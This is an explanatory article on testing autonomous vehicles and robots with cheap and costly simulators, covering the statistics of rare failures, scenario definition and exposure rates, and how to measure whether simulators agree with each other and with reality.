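# Testing autonomous agents in stages with cheap and costly simulators

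## Why safety tests use several simulators

Simulation-based safety testing runs an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or a warehouse robot, inside a computer model of its surroundings to learn how and how often it fails. Engineers call this system the *system under test*. Each test runs a *scenario*, which sets the starting situation and the behaviour of everyone else in it. For example, a car nears a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour while a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Developers seldom rely on one simulator. They run huge numbers of scenarios in a fast, simplified program (a *cheap simulator*), far fewer in a slow, realistic one (a *costly simulator*), and a handful on a test track or public road. This mix, along with each part's share of the budget, is the *simulator portfolio*.

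Physical trials alone would make more convincing evidence. They fall short because serious failures are rare, and a short calculation shows by how much.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a system fails on any one trial with probability $p$, and the trials are independent. The chance that $n$ trials all pass is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who has seen $n$ passes and no failure can rule out large values of $p$, because a large $p$ would almost certainly have produced a failure by then. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

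$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

It takes 300 trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure probability $p$ is below 1%, and 300,000 to support a claim that it is below one in 100,000. This calculation is exact apart from rounding, but looser formulas are also in use. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) covers the no-failure case with Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that does not use the fact that $p$ is small. For a claim of below one in 100,000, that bound requires about 18 billion trials without a failure.

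In 2016, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, applied the exact formula to self-driving cars, with each mile as a trial. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ and $n$ is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives a similar rate of 1.10.

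The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how much driving it would take to measure the rates of deaths and more common events, or to show that those rates are lower than for human drivers. The years in the table are for the same fleet of 100 cars.

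| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures on the way | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

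Driving can settle the question for crashes, given a few years or a larger fleet, but not for deaths before the cars go on sale. Waymo, the robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's minimum, but it drove them while already running a ride-hailing service. Its comparison with human drivers still relies on events more common than deaths. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes involving serious injury or worse per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.21, and includes deaths only as part of that category.

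The RAND conclusion assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes during the count. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes remarks by Lorenzo Strigini on a system-safety mailing list, in which he agrees with the conclusion and states this assumption. A developer who updates the driving software or opens in a new city breaks the assumption, and on a strict reading the count then goes back to zero.

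### Counting failures in simulation

Simulated crashes hurt nobody, and a simulator can run all night on many machines. The obvious procedure is to draw scenarios at random from the *exposure distribution*, which describes how often each situation occurs in real use, run each one, and count. The *failure probability* is the chance that a run drawn this way ends in a defined failure. With $N$ runs, the plain Monte Carlo estimate is the fraction that fail:

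$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{\text{run } i \text{ fails}\}, \qquad \text{relative error} = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}}{p} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{pN}}.$$

The estimate is right on average, whatever $p$ is. Its relative error, the standard error as a fraction of $p$, is where the trouble lies. Since $pN$ is the expected number of failures, precision depends on how many failures the tester has seen, and the passes contribute next to nothing. A 10% standard error takes about 100 failures. (Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles come from the same rule: 96 deaths pin the rate down to within 20% at 95% confidence.)

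If an agent fails with probability $p = 10^{-5}$ per run, observing 100 failures takes about 10 million runs. At 30 seconds a run, that is 300 million seconds, or 9.5 years of computing. A thousand machines would finish in three and a half days, but the tester would still have to pay for all 9.5 machine-years, and again for each new software version. At $p = 10^{-7}$, each version would take 950 machine-years.

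Too few samples can produce a misleading answer. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) repeats plain Monte Carlo 30 times at each of several sample sizes, on a structural-engineering problem with a failure probability of about 1.5 in 100,000. With 64,000 samples, the expected number of failures is just under one, and a substantial fraction of the repetitions contain no failures and so estimate the probability as exactly zero. For those repetitions, the $3/n$ bound puts the probability below about 4.7 in 100,000, which is correct here and much less reassuring than an estimate of zero.

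Brute force works when runs are fast enough. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes two cars meeting at an intersection in HighwayEnv, a very simple driving simulator, with sensor noise chosen so that failures would occur at a reasonable rate. One of the four scenarios took 707.2 million runs to produce 1,028 failures, a rate of 1.45 in a million with a relative error of about 3%. Another failed about 500 times as often and needed only 2.5 million runs. The four scenarios together took three weeks on a dedicated computer cluster. If each run had taken 30 seconds, the 707.2 million runs alone would have taken about 670 machine-years.

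Statisticians can reduce the number of runs needed, chiefly through importance sampling, which draws failures more often than they occur and reweights them, and splitting, which restarts the runs that come closest to failing. *Safe Start* (2026) describes the aim as a number of runs that grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$. Even so, a realistic simulator can be too slow for the runs still needed, and the failure count from a faster, less realistic simulator may not match the count the realistic one would give.

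### What fidelity means

*Fidelity* is how closely a simulator reproduces what the system would meet and cause in the real setting. Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026), in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*, a review covering engineering and medicine, describe a high-fidelity model as one that predicts accurately, typically at a high cost. For a vehicle or robot it helps to ask what exactly the programmers have simplified:

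- **Sensing.** A cheap simulator may hand the car the pedestrian's position as a pair of numbers with some noise added. A costly one generates the camera image or the laser returns and leaves the car to find the pedestrian.
- **Motion.** A vehicle can be a point that changes speed on command, or a body with tyres, brakes and weight.
- **Other parties.** Pedestrians and drivers may follow a fixed script, or they may react to what the car does.
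- **The system itself.** The test may run the full driving software, or a short formula standing in for it.

Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, ran one scenario in two simulators. A car approaches a crosswalk from 55 metres away at 25 miles per hour while a pedestrian crosses at one metre per second. In the simpler simulator, the car works from noisy readings of the pedestrian's position and speed. The other, NVIDIA's industrial simulator DriveSim, models vehicle dynamics accurately and can generate sensor data. The team ran 265,450 time steps in the simpler simulator and then 4,060 in DriveSim. The DriveSim steps took 10 hours, and at that pace DriveSim would have needed about 27 days to run the other 265,450.

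The example also shows why "high fidelity" is a poor label for a simulator as a whole. At both levels, a search algorithm moved the pedestrian, and the driving software was the same short formula for following the vehicle ahead, modified to ignore pedestrians until they were in the street and then treat them as vehicles. DriveSim made the physics more realistic but not the driver, a limit that Koren and colleagues acknowledge.

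A simplified simulator can produce spurious failures, which result from its inaccuracy and would never happen on a road. It can also miss failures that depend on something it leaves out, such as glare on a camera lens. Developers therefore have to measure how closely two simulators agree before they substitute one for the other.

### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Testers run simulations for two different purposes, and Corso and colleagues give each a formal definition. Write $x$ for everything the environment does during a run, $p(x)$ for how probable that is in real use, and $f(x)$ for the sequence of events that follows. *Failure search*, which the literature calls falsification, looks for any $x$ for which $f(x)$ breaks the safety requirement. A common refinement looks for the most probable such $x$. Rate estimation computes

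$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \text{ breaks the requirement}\}\big],$$

which adds up the probability of every failing $x$. An engineer who wants to repair the system needs examples. A regulator deciding whether to approve it needs the rate.

A search finds failures quickly because it uses each near miss to choose the next run. As a result, the failure rate in the test no longer indicates the failure rate on the road. If 400 of 1,000 runs chosen this way end in a collision, the 40% measures how good the search is at finding collisions. A search that finds no failures is just as hard to interpret, because its runs were not drawn from the exposure distribution, as the $3/n$ bound requires.

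Searches also often converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the others unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). If a car has ten unrelated faults, each causing a crash once in a million runs, a search that finds one of them a thousand times has found only a tenth of the risk. Koren and colleagues acknowledge such a bias in their own method, which starts from a failure in the cheap simulator and looks for a similar one in the costly simulator. They write that this bias "could be a critical flaw" when estimating a total failure probability, since some failures in the costly simulator may have no close counterpart in the cheap one.

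Published scores often fail to distinguish failures in chosen tests from failure rates in real driving. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving software, for adding up failures over a chosen set of test cases without accounting for how often those cases occur on real roads. The paper also describes a collection of 52 scenarios of which only 4 were distinct. The other 48 differed from those 4 only in objects that didn't affect how the car should drive.

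Plain Monte Carlo has the opposite weakness. It estimates failure rates without bias but is very inefficient at finding failures. In the hardest scenario of the intersection experiment, it found one failure per 688,000 runs. If a failure has a one-in-100,000 chance of occurring in each run, 100,000 random runs will miss it 37% of the time.

Some newer methods both find failures and estimate how often they occur. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that a method designed to estimate the failure rate can also find failures and identify the most likely ones, because it encounters them while mapping where they lie. That seems right, but the reverse does not hold, since even a large collection of failures does not by itself give a failure rate.

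### AI agents and the order of the work

An *AI agent* is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools over many steps. For example, it might read a customer's complaint, look up the order in a database and issue a refund. Testers of agents face a similar problem, because the most worrying failures are rare and testing on real accounts can lose money or delete files. To have 95% confidence that fewer than one task in a million ends in such a loss, a company needs to run 3 million tasks without one. At ten minutes each, these tasks take 57 years of running time. Running many copies at once shortens the wait but does not reduce the total cost. The assumption that Strigini identified is also harder to defend for agents, since users keep giving them new kinds of work.

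Developers of vehicles and robots follow a fairly regular order of work. They first define what counts as a failure and how often each situation occurs, since they can't estimate a failure probability without both. They choose simulators and check how far these agree with one another and with physical trials. Then they search for failures, mostly in the cheap simulator, and repair what they can. The search comes before the estimate because the failures it finds show where an efficient estimator should concentrate its runs. After estimating the failure rate, they combine the cheap runs, the costly runs and the few physical trials into one figure with an error bar, and decide whether the system may move on to a more realistic or riskier stage. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation and scenario testing to supplement road miles, but doubted that even these could establish a car's safety before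 the public began to use it. They expected pilot programmes to be an essential intermediate step, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing the liability.

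## Defining scenarios, failures and how often situations occur

Vehicle developers usually settle the definition of failure and the exposure distribution through *scenario-based testing*. They list the kinds of situation the vehicle will meet, measure how often each occurs, define what counts as failure, and test the vehicle on examples of each kind. ISO 34502 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) sets out such a procedure for motorways and other limited-access highways. Developers first state a safety target, such as preventing every accident that a competent and careful human driver would prevent. They then define the range of relevant situations, pick out those with a *risk factor* (anything that makes harm more likely or more severe), divide the tests among simulators, tracks and roads, run them, and compare the results with the target. If the system falls short, they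 change it and repeat the process.

### From the operating domain to a single run

The work starts with the operating domain, the conditions in which the developers intend the system to work. A companion standard, ISO 34503, groups these conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, which are roughly the road, the weather and the traffic. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), the standard also has a separate term for the conditions the vehicle will actually meet, as opposed to those it can handle. The exposure distribution has to describe the conditions the vehicle will meet, which for a car that can drive in snow but works only in Phoenix include almost no snow.

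Suppose the operating domain is a motorway, where other cars sometimes cut in. Engineers describe such a situation at three levels. The scheme comes from people connected with the German research project PEGASUS, and *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) defines the levels.

A *functional scenario* describes a situation in words, such as a cut-in, where a car in the next lane moves into the gap ahead of the vehicle under test. A *logical scenario* describes it with parameters and their ranges. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) uses three parameters for a cut-in: the gap when it happens (0.9 to 120 metres), the speed of the vehicle under test (0 to 50 metres per second), and the ratio of the other car's speed to that speed (0.1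 to 2). A *concrete scenario* fixes one value for each, such as a 20-metre gap, 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour) and a ratio of 0.8, which puts the other car at 24 metres per second. Only a concrete scenario can be run, and it becomes a test case once engineers add the expected behaviour and choose the equipment.

The scheme is popular, but its definitions are loose. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) notes that they are purely verbal and that some scenario-description languages depart from them, so one team's logical scenario may not run unchanged in another team's tools.

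### How often cut-ins happen

De Gelder and Op den Camp took their figures from 63 hours of recordings, in which 20 experienced drivers repeatedly drove a fixed 50-kilometre route. Software labelled what each nearby vehicle was doing, and a search for the sequence of labels that matches a cut-in found 297 of them, or 4.71 per hour. Exposure consists of this rate and the distribution of parameters among cut-ins, which matters because most cut-ins are harmless and a few are very tight.

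The parameters have to be fitted jointly. If drivers mostly pull in close when they are going faster than the car behind, a model that treats gap and speed as independent will produce too many close cut-ins by slow cars, which are the dangerous ones. De Gelder and Op den Camp use *kernel density estimation*, which puts a small smooth hill of probability over every recorded event and adds the hills up:

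$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{N h^d}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right).$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th recorded cut-in, $N$ is the number of recorded cut-ins (297), $d$ is the number of parameters (three), $K$ is the shape of the hill and $h$ is its width. A larger $h$ spreads probability further from the recorded events, to cut-ins tighter than any in the recordings.

Rare situations matter most. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) plots the crashes of three simulated vehicles against cut-in frequencies from human driving, and the crashes lie where the frequency is close to zero. More data helps only up to a point, because each parameter added to the description of a situation spreads the same events over a larger space. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) draws on 414,770 cut-ins from a Michigan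 driving programme and describes each with only two numbers, the distance between the vehicles and how fast it is changing.

### Writing the failure test

A collision is the obvious definition of failure. Many teams also use *time to collision*, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. In the concrete scenario above, the gap closes at 6 metres per second, so the time to collision starts at 20/6, or 3.3 seconds. Suppose the vehicle takes 0.92 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, which are the average reaction time and the braking limit in de Gelder and Op den Camp's model of a human driver. With closing speed $\Delta v$, reaction time $t_r$ and braking $a$, the gap it needs to avoid a collision is

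$$g = \Delta v\, t_r + \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2a} = 5.5 + 3.0 = 8.5 \text{ metres}.$$

The same calculation for several starting gaps gives the results below. A run fails the stricter test if its time to collision ever drops below one second.

| Gap at cut-in | Lowest time to collision | Collision test | One-second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2.4 s | pass | pass |
| 12 m | 1.1 s | pass | pass |
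| 10 m | 0.7 s | pass | fail |
| 8 m | 0 s | fail | fail |

The second column is a continuous safety score, which carries more information than either label. The collision test gives the first three runs the same result, although the third ended with 1.5 metres to spare. De Gelder and Op den Camp simulated 10,000 random cut-ins, in which their model driver collided 24 times. They ranked all the runs by a continuous score, the lowest time to collision, and concentrated a second round of runs around the worst. This cut the standard error from about 20% of the estimate to about 3%. When they simulated the approach to a slower vehicle, none of the 10,000 random runs ended in a collision. The scores still ranked those runs, whereas pass or fail labels would not have shown where to look next.

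Storing the score also lets testers change the threshold without rerunning anything. Gong, Feng and Pan (2022), in *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis*, record the smallest distance between the two cars and count an accident when it falls below a chosen value. The threshold still needs to be chosen carefully because it affects the failure probability. At these speeds, raising the one-second threshold to 1.5 seconds would fail every cut-in below 14.5 metres instead of every cut-in below 11.5 metres. No single score suits every situation. For example, time to collision is infinite when a car follows two metres behind another at the same speed, even though such a small gap can be dangerous.

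Some failures should count after a single run, while others should be judged by their rate. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, would fail a vehicle for any collision when other road users behave reasonably. But even a good vehicle will sometimes crash when another driver cuts in recklessly, so the tester has to consider how often that happens. They calculate the tolerable share of failures in a class of scenarios by dividing the tolerable failure rate by the exposure, which is how often the scenario occurs. If a regulator accepted one cut-in collision per 100,000 hours, and cut-ins occurred 4.71 times per hour, the vehicle could collide in about 2 of every million cut-ins. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this takes about 1.4 million random cut-ins without a collision.

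Where serious outcomes are too rare to measure, Myers and Saigol suggest counting milder ones, on the principle from workplace safety that minor and major accidents rise and fall together. This is reasonable when a vehicle misjudges gaps, but less convincing when it fails to detect the other car at all, because that failure may produce few near misses before the first crash.

### Adding up an overall rate

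Once each class has an exposure $e_c$ (occurrences per hour) and a conditional failure probability, the overall rate is a sum over the classes:

$$\text{failures per hour} = \sum_c e_c \, P(\text{failure} \mid c).$$

De Gelder and Op den Camp report both quantities for three classes, all with the simulated human driver.

| Situation | Occurrences per hour | Collision probability each time | Collisions per hour |
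|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 20.6 | 0.000781 | 0.0161 |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 4.71 | 0.00206 | 0.0097 |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 4.63 | 0.00000256 | 0.00001 |
| Total | | | 0.0258 |

A braking vehicle is less than half as dangerous as a cut-in, but braking vehicles contribute more collisions because they are over four times as common. Adding up the collisions from each class gives the right total only if the classes don't overlap. Otherwise, the sum counts some collisions twice.

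The total of one collision every 39 hours is far too high for human drivers. At 60 miles per hour it means a crash every 2,300 miles, while the RAND figures imply one reported crash per 526,000 miles. De Gelder and Op den Camp present the driver model as a proof of concept and say its realism needs evidence.

An error in the exposure estimate directly changes the result, however good the simulator is. If cut-ins are really twice as common as in the recordings, the second row doubles and the total rises by 38%. Counting error is a smaller concern than unrepresentative recording conditions, because 297 events are enough to estimate the hourly rate to within about 6%. The drivers made the recordings in daylight and good weather on one route, and the rate may be quite different at night or in another city.

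Errors in the shape of the distribution can be far worse. *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2025) fitted the exposure distribution to 2,916 cut-ins from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. It used two methods, kernel density estimation and a normalizing flow, which is a neural network that learns to stretch a simple bell curve into the shape of the data. With the same driver model, kernel density estimation gave a collision probability roughly 40 times higher than the flow did. The flow generally fitted unseen cut-ins better, but had no advantage on the extreme ones, where collisions happen. The true collision probability was unknown, so neither estimate could be checked against it. More simulation would not have helped, because random variation between runs contributed little to the uncertainty.

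### Where the list of situations comes from

The sum also leaves out any situation that is missing from the list. Developers draw on four main sources, which miss different things.

**Expert catalogues** come from reasoning about roads, manoeuvres and sensors, so they can include events that have never happened. They don't give the frequency of events, and they leave out any that the experts didn't think of. *New International Standard Issued for the Scenario-Based Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022), a summary of ISO 34502 by Japan's industry ministry (METI), however, describes a way to derive scenarios "without omission" by sorting dangerous factors according to whether they affect recognition, judgement or operation.

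**Crash reports** show which situations have hurt people, but not how often the same situations ended well. They also describe human drivers' mistakes, so a tester is unlikely to find in them the kind of failure that only an automated vehicle would make. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that tracked the front half of an articulated bus, ignored the back half and drove into it.

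**Logged driving**, cut into segments, is the only one of the four that supplies frequencies directly. Waymo builds test scenarios from its logs this way, and testers of AI agents can similarly replay recorded user conversations. Logs lack events too rare to have happened yet, and the rules for cutting them into segments can miss some of what was recorded. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten classes from the highD dataset, but about 25% of the recorded moments belonged to no class. There was no vehicle ahead in those moments, and one more class would have covered them.

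**Generated traffic** can include millions of rare combinations, but they aren't guaranteed to be realistic. A practitioner interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, raised this concern about AI-generated scenarios. *From Research to Practice* (2026) describes a compromise that selects real scenarios, learns how their parameters vary together, and generates plausible variations. Practitioners liked the idea but still had to define how much coverage was enough.

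Coverage scores do not answer that question, because they only measure how much of a list somebody wrote has been tested. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides five parameters into 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 intervals and reports 100% coverage of each parameter after just over 1,000 runs. The intervals can be combined in 15,120 ways, so that many runs can test at most about 7% of the combinations. Weather is not one of the five parameters. The practitioners in *In the Driver's Seat* knew of no established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient.

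### Situations nobody listed

The main objection to this approach is that a catalogue cannot include situations nobody thought of. Philip Koopman (2018), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates this with a calculation. Suppose a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and its developers drive it a billion miles and fix every problem they find. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the developers see each kind about ten times and can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, they see only about 1% of them, and fixing those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to just 1.01 million.

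Ordinary objects can create surprising situations. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. The objects are nearly the same, but in the second case the car has to stay stopped until the worker turns the sign. A catalogue could list every object and still omit combinations like this.

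Engineers can estimate how often unlisted situations occur by sampling real driving at random. If they check 3,000 randomly chosen hours and everything fits a class on the list, the $3/n$ rule puts unlisted situations below one per 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence. They can then add a row for "everything else" to the overall sum, with an exposure of at most 0.001 per hour and an unknown failure probability. This is much better than leaving the row out, but lowering the bound takes a lot more driving. If every unlisted situation might end in a crash, getting the row below one crash per 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of driving, and a bound for deaths again takes hundreds of millions of miles. ISO 34502 has an annex on random testing for unknown critical scenarios, but random tests in a simulator can only recombine what its programmers put there.

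The other reply is to keep monitoring after release, when a fleet covers far more miles than any test programme. The draft guidance for the new UN regulation, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), includes in-service monitoring and incident reporting. Monitoring works well in Koopman's first case and hardly at all in his second, and an operator can use its own incidents to tell which case it is in. After a billion miles, practically all surprises in the first case are of a kind seen before, while 99% of those in the second are new. Repairs can also fail. Koopman cites a news report from March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He thinks that catching enough rare situations to make the remaining risk acceptable is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. Until then, he expects robotaxis to depend on remote human assistants, who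 can help only if the car detects that it can't handle a situation and requests help.

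## Choosing simulators and measuring how far they agree

Once developers have a list of scenarios and a test for failure, they must choose where to run the scenarios. The options differ widely in cost, and each can reveal only some kinds of failure.

| Simulator | Cost | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple motion model with perfect sensing | Lowest; hundreds of millions of runs are feasible | Bad decisions about gaps, speeds and right of way | Failures that start with a sensor, a tyre or a delay |
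| Log replay (recorded traffic, new software) | Low, once somebody has recorded the drives | How new software handles situations that real cars met | How other drivers would have reacted to it |
| Reactive traffic | Low to moderate | Merging, yielding and other negotiation | Sensor failures, and behaviour missing from the driver models |
| Full sensor rendering | High; about 9 seconds per time step in the DriveSim experiment | Objects that the system fails to see, and what follows | Effects that the programmers left out, such as an unusual reflection |
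| Learned world model | High; usually needs data-centre chips | Scenes that nobody has modelled by hand | Whether the outcome obeys physics |
| Real hardware fed with simulated input | Highest; no faster than real time, and it ties up a machine | Processing delays and mechanical behaviour | Failures caused by details missing from the simulated input |

The order is only rough. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) describes SIMPLER, a rendered simulator for robot arms that runs on one consumer graphics card at seven times the speed of a real trial.

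In log replay, the recorded cars repeat what they did originally, whatever the car under test does. If the new software brakes two seconds earlier than the car that made the recording, the vehicle behind drives into it, a crash that a real driver would probably have avoided. Reactive traffic solves this problem but depends on a model of how people drive, which can be badly wrong. The model driver in de Gelder and Op den Camp's study crashed every 39 hours.

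Rendered images can look right to a person and still mislead a neural network. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, Octo-Base, a network that controls robot arms, never succeeded when the simulated arm had its default colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time after they matched the colours to the real arm. When they wrapped a real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base coped worse than a second network, as it had in simulation.

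A *learned world model* is a neural network trained on video to generate what a system's sensors would pick up after its latest action. Testers can describe or edit a scene instead of building it. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team adapted the company's video generator, Veo, to robot arms and used it to look for dangerous behaviour. When told to close a laptop, the simulated robot did so without first removing a pair of scissors, and a real robot did the same when the team set up the scene with props. The runs lasted only eight seconds, though. Objects could also appear from nowhere, so a failure in a run may come from the simulator rather than the robot.

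Feeding simulated input to real hardware can help locate an error. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, found that success rates in their simulator did not at first track real ones well enough to rank robots' control software. They ran a real arm on simulated camera images and concluded that the mismatch came more from the images than from the physics. In a vehicle, the same arrangement can expose processing delays. At 30 metres per second, an extra tenth of a second adds 3 metres to the stopping distance.

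### The Waymo World Model

The most prominent learned world model in driving is Waymo's, announced on 6 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes, and trained it further to produce lidar data (laser measurements of distance) as well as camera images.

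Engineers control the model in three ways. They can feed it driving actions, for example to check whether a car that yielded could safely have gone ahead. They can rearrange the roads, traffic signals and other road users. Or they can describe a change in words, such as a different time of day, snow, or an invented scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded in the same place. Long scenes need more computing and their quality drifts, so Waymo also made a more efficient version for them.

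Waymo has published videos of these scenes but no measure of their accuracy. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Waymo cited internal benchmarks and its cars' crash record. The crash record is evidence about the cars, and it could be just as good if the simulator were poor and the engineers had learned mainly from road driving.

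In the same article, Koopman objects, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" There may be none for a tornado, since probably nobody has sensor recordings of a robotaxi meeting one. But Waymo has recorded a vast number of ordinary drives, and it could publish how its cars behave in the real and simulated versions of the same drives. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* has since succeeded Genie 3, and Waymo would need new measurements if it switched.

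*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) explains why realistic video is weak evidence that a world model is accurate. A model trained on recorded driving has mostly seen the actions that human drivers take, so it has to extrapolate when the software under test does something they rarely do, such as swerving hard at a junction. The team compared two driving world models, and the one with better image quality was worse at following commanded actions. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result shows that good images don't guarantee correct responses.

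Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence, each building on the last:

1. The video looks plausible.
2. Different actions lead to different outcomes.
3. The developers state the conditions and length of run for which the model is valid, and the simulator refuses anything else.
4. Testers can tell the simulator's errors from the system's failures.
5. Within the stated conditions, simulated results correlate with real ones.

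They measured the first two levels and part of the third. They consider a simulated result evidence of safety only at the fifth level, which requires paired runs.

### Running the same scenarios twice

*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a paper on simulated rain, distinguishes two ways to judge a simulator. Testers can compare the simulated conditions with physical measurements or compare how the system behaves in each setting. Comparing behaviour is closer to what a safety tester needs to know, because a subtle inaccuracy may affect the system even when an obvious one does not.

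To compare behaviour in two simulators, the tester runs the same software in both, with the same starting positions and scripted movements. Small differences in set-up can look like disagreement, so *SimFusion* (2026), a study of two driving systems in cheap and costly simulators, checked for one of the systems that pedestrians followed matching paths in both simulators. Running the costly simulator twice also helps, because some simulators give different results on identical runs. If the second run reproduces only 80% of the failures from the first, a cheap simulator that also reproduces 80% of them agrees with the costly one about as well as the two costly runs agree with each other.

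Suppose a team makes 1,000 paired runs, with these results:

| | Fails in costly simulator | Passes in costly simulator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in cheap simulator | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Passes in cheap simulator | 40 | 940 | 980 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The results match in 950 runs, so agreement is 95%. That sounds excellent, but a program that printed "pass" every time would also score 95%. The cheap simulator catches only 10 of the 50 failures, or 20%, and half of its 20 alarms are false. Counting each failure as 1 and each pass as 0, the correlation between the two sets of results is

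$$\phi = \frac{10 \times 940 - 10 \times 40}{\sqrt{20 \times 980 \times 50 \times 950}} \approx 0.29.$$

This measure of agreement would be 0 if the results were unrelated and 1 if they were identical. It also determines how much the cheap runs can make an estimate based on the costly ones more precise.

Even with 1,000 pairs, only the 50 failures in the costly simulator count toward the catch rate, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 11% to 33%. At one failure per 100,000 runs, collecting 50 failures would take about 5 million runs in the costly simulator.

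A check that needs fewer runs is to rerun only the cheap simulator's failures in the costly one, as *SimFusion* did. In the example, this takes 20 costly runs and removes all 10 false alarms, but it doesn't find the 40 missed failures. To find any of those, the team also has to rerun some of the 980 passes. A random 100 would turn up about four.

Continuous scores provide more information than pass/fail results from the same pairs. The team might find that the cheap simulator consistently overestimates the smallest gap between two vehicles by half a metre. Raising its failure threshold by half a metre would then catch many of the 40 missed failures.

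Developers can compare a simulator with real driving in the same way. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, describes how her company, Waabi, recreates real drives in its simulator, runs the same software release and measures how far the two paths diverge. The score is

$$\text{realism} = (1 - \text{average relative distance}) \times 100,$$

and Waabi reports 99.7%. Urtasun argues that it isn't enough to compare overall statistics, such as the number of times the vehicle brakes hard. The numbers could match even if the vehicle brakes for imaginary pedestrians in simulation and for scraps of tyre on the road.

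She is right about that, but the 99.7% is hard to interpret because she doesn't say what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the length of the drive, a vehicle that covers 600 metres in 20 seconds could be off by 1.8 metres on average, or about half a lane. Her five published examples are also ordinary manoeuvres, such as changing lanes and making room for merging traffic, but a safety tester would want the score for near misses.

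### Robot policies in simulation and on hardware

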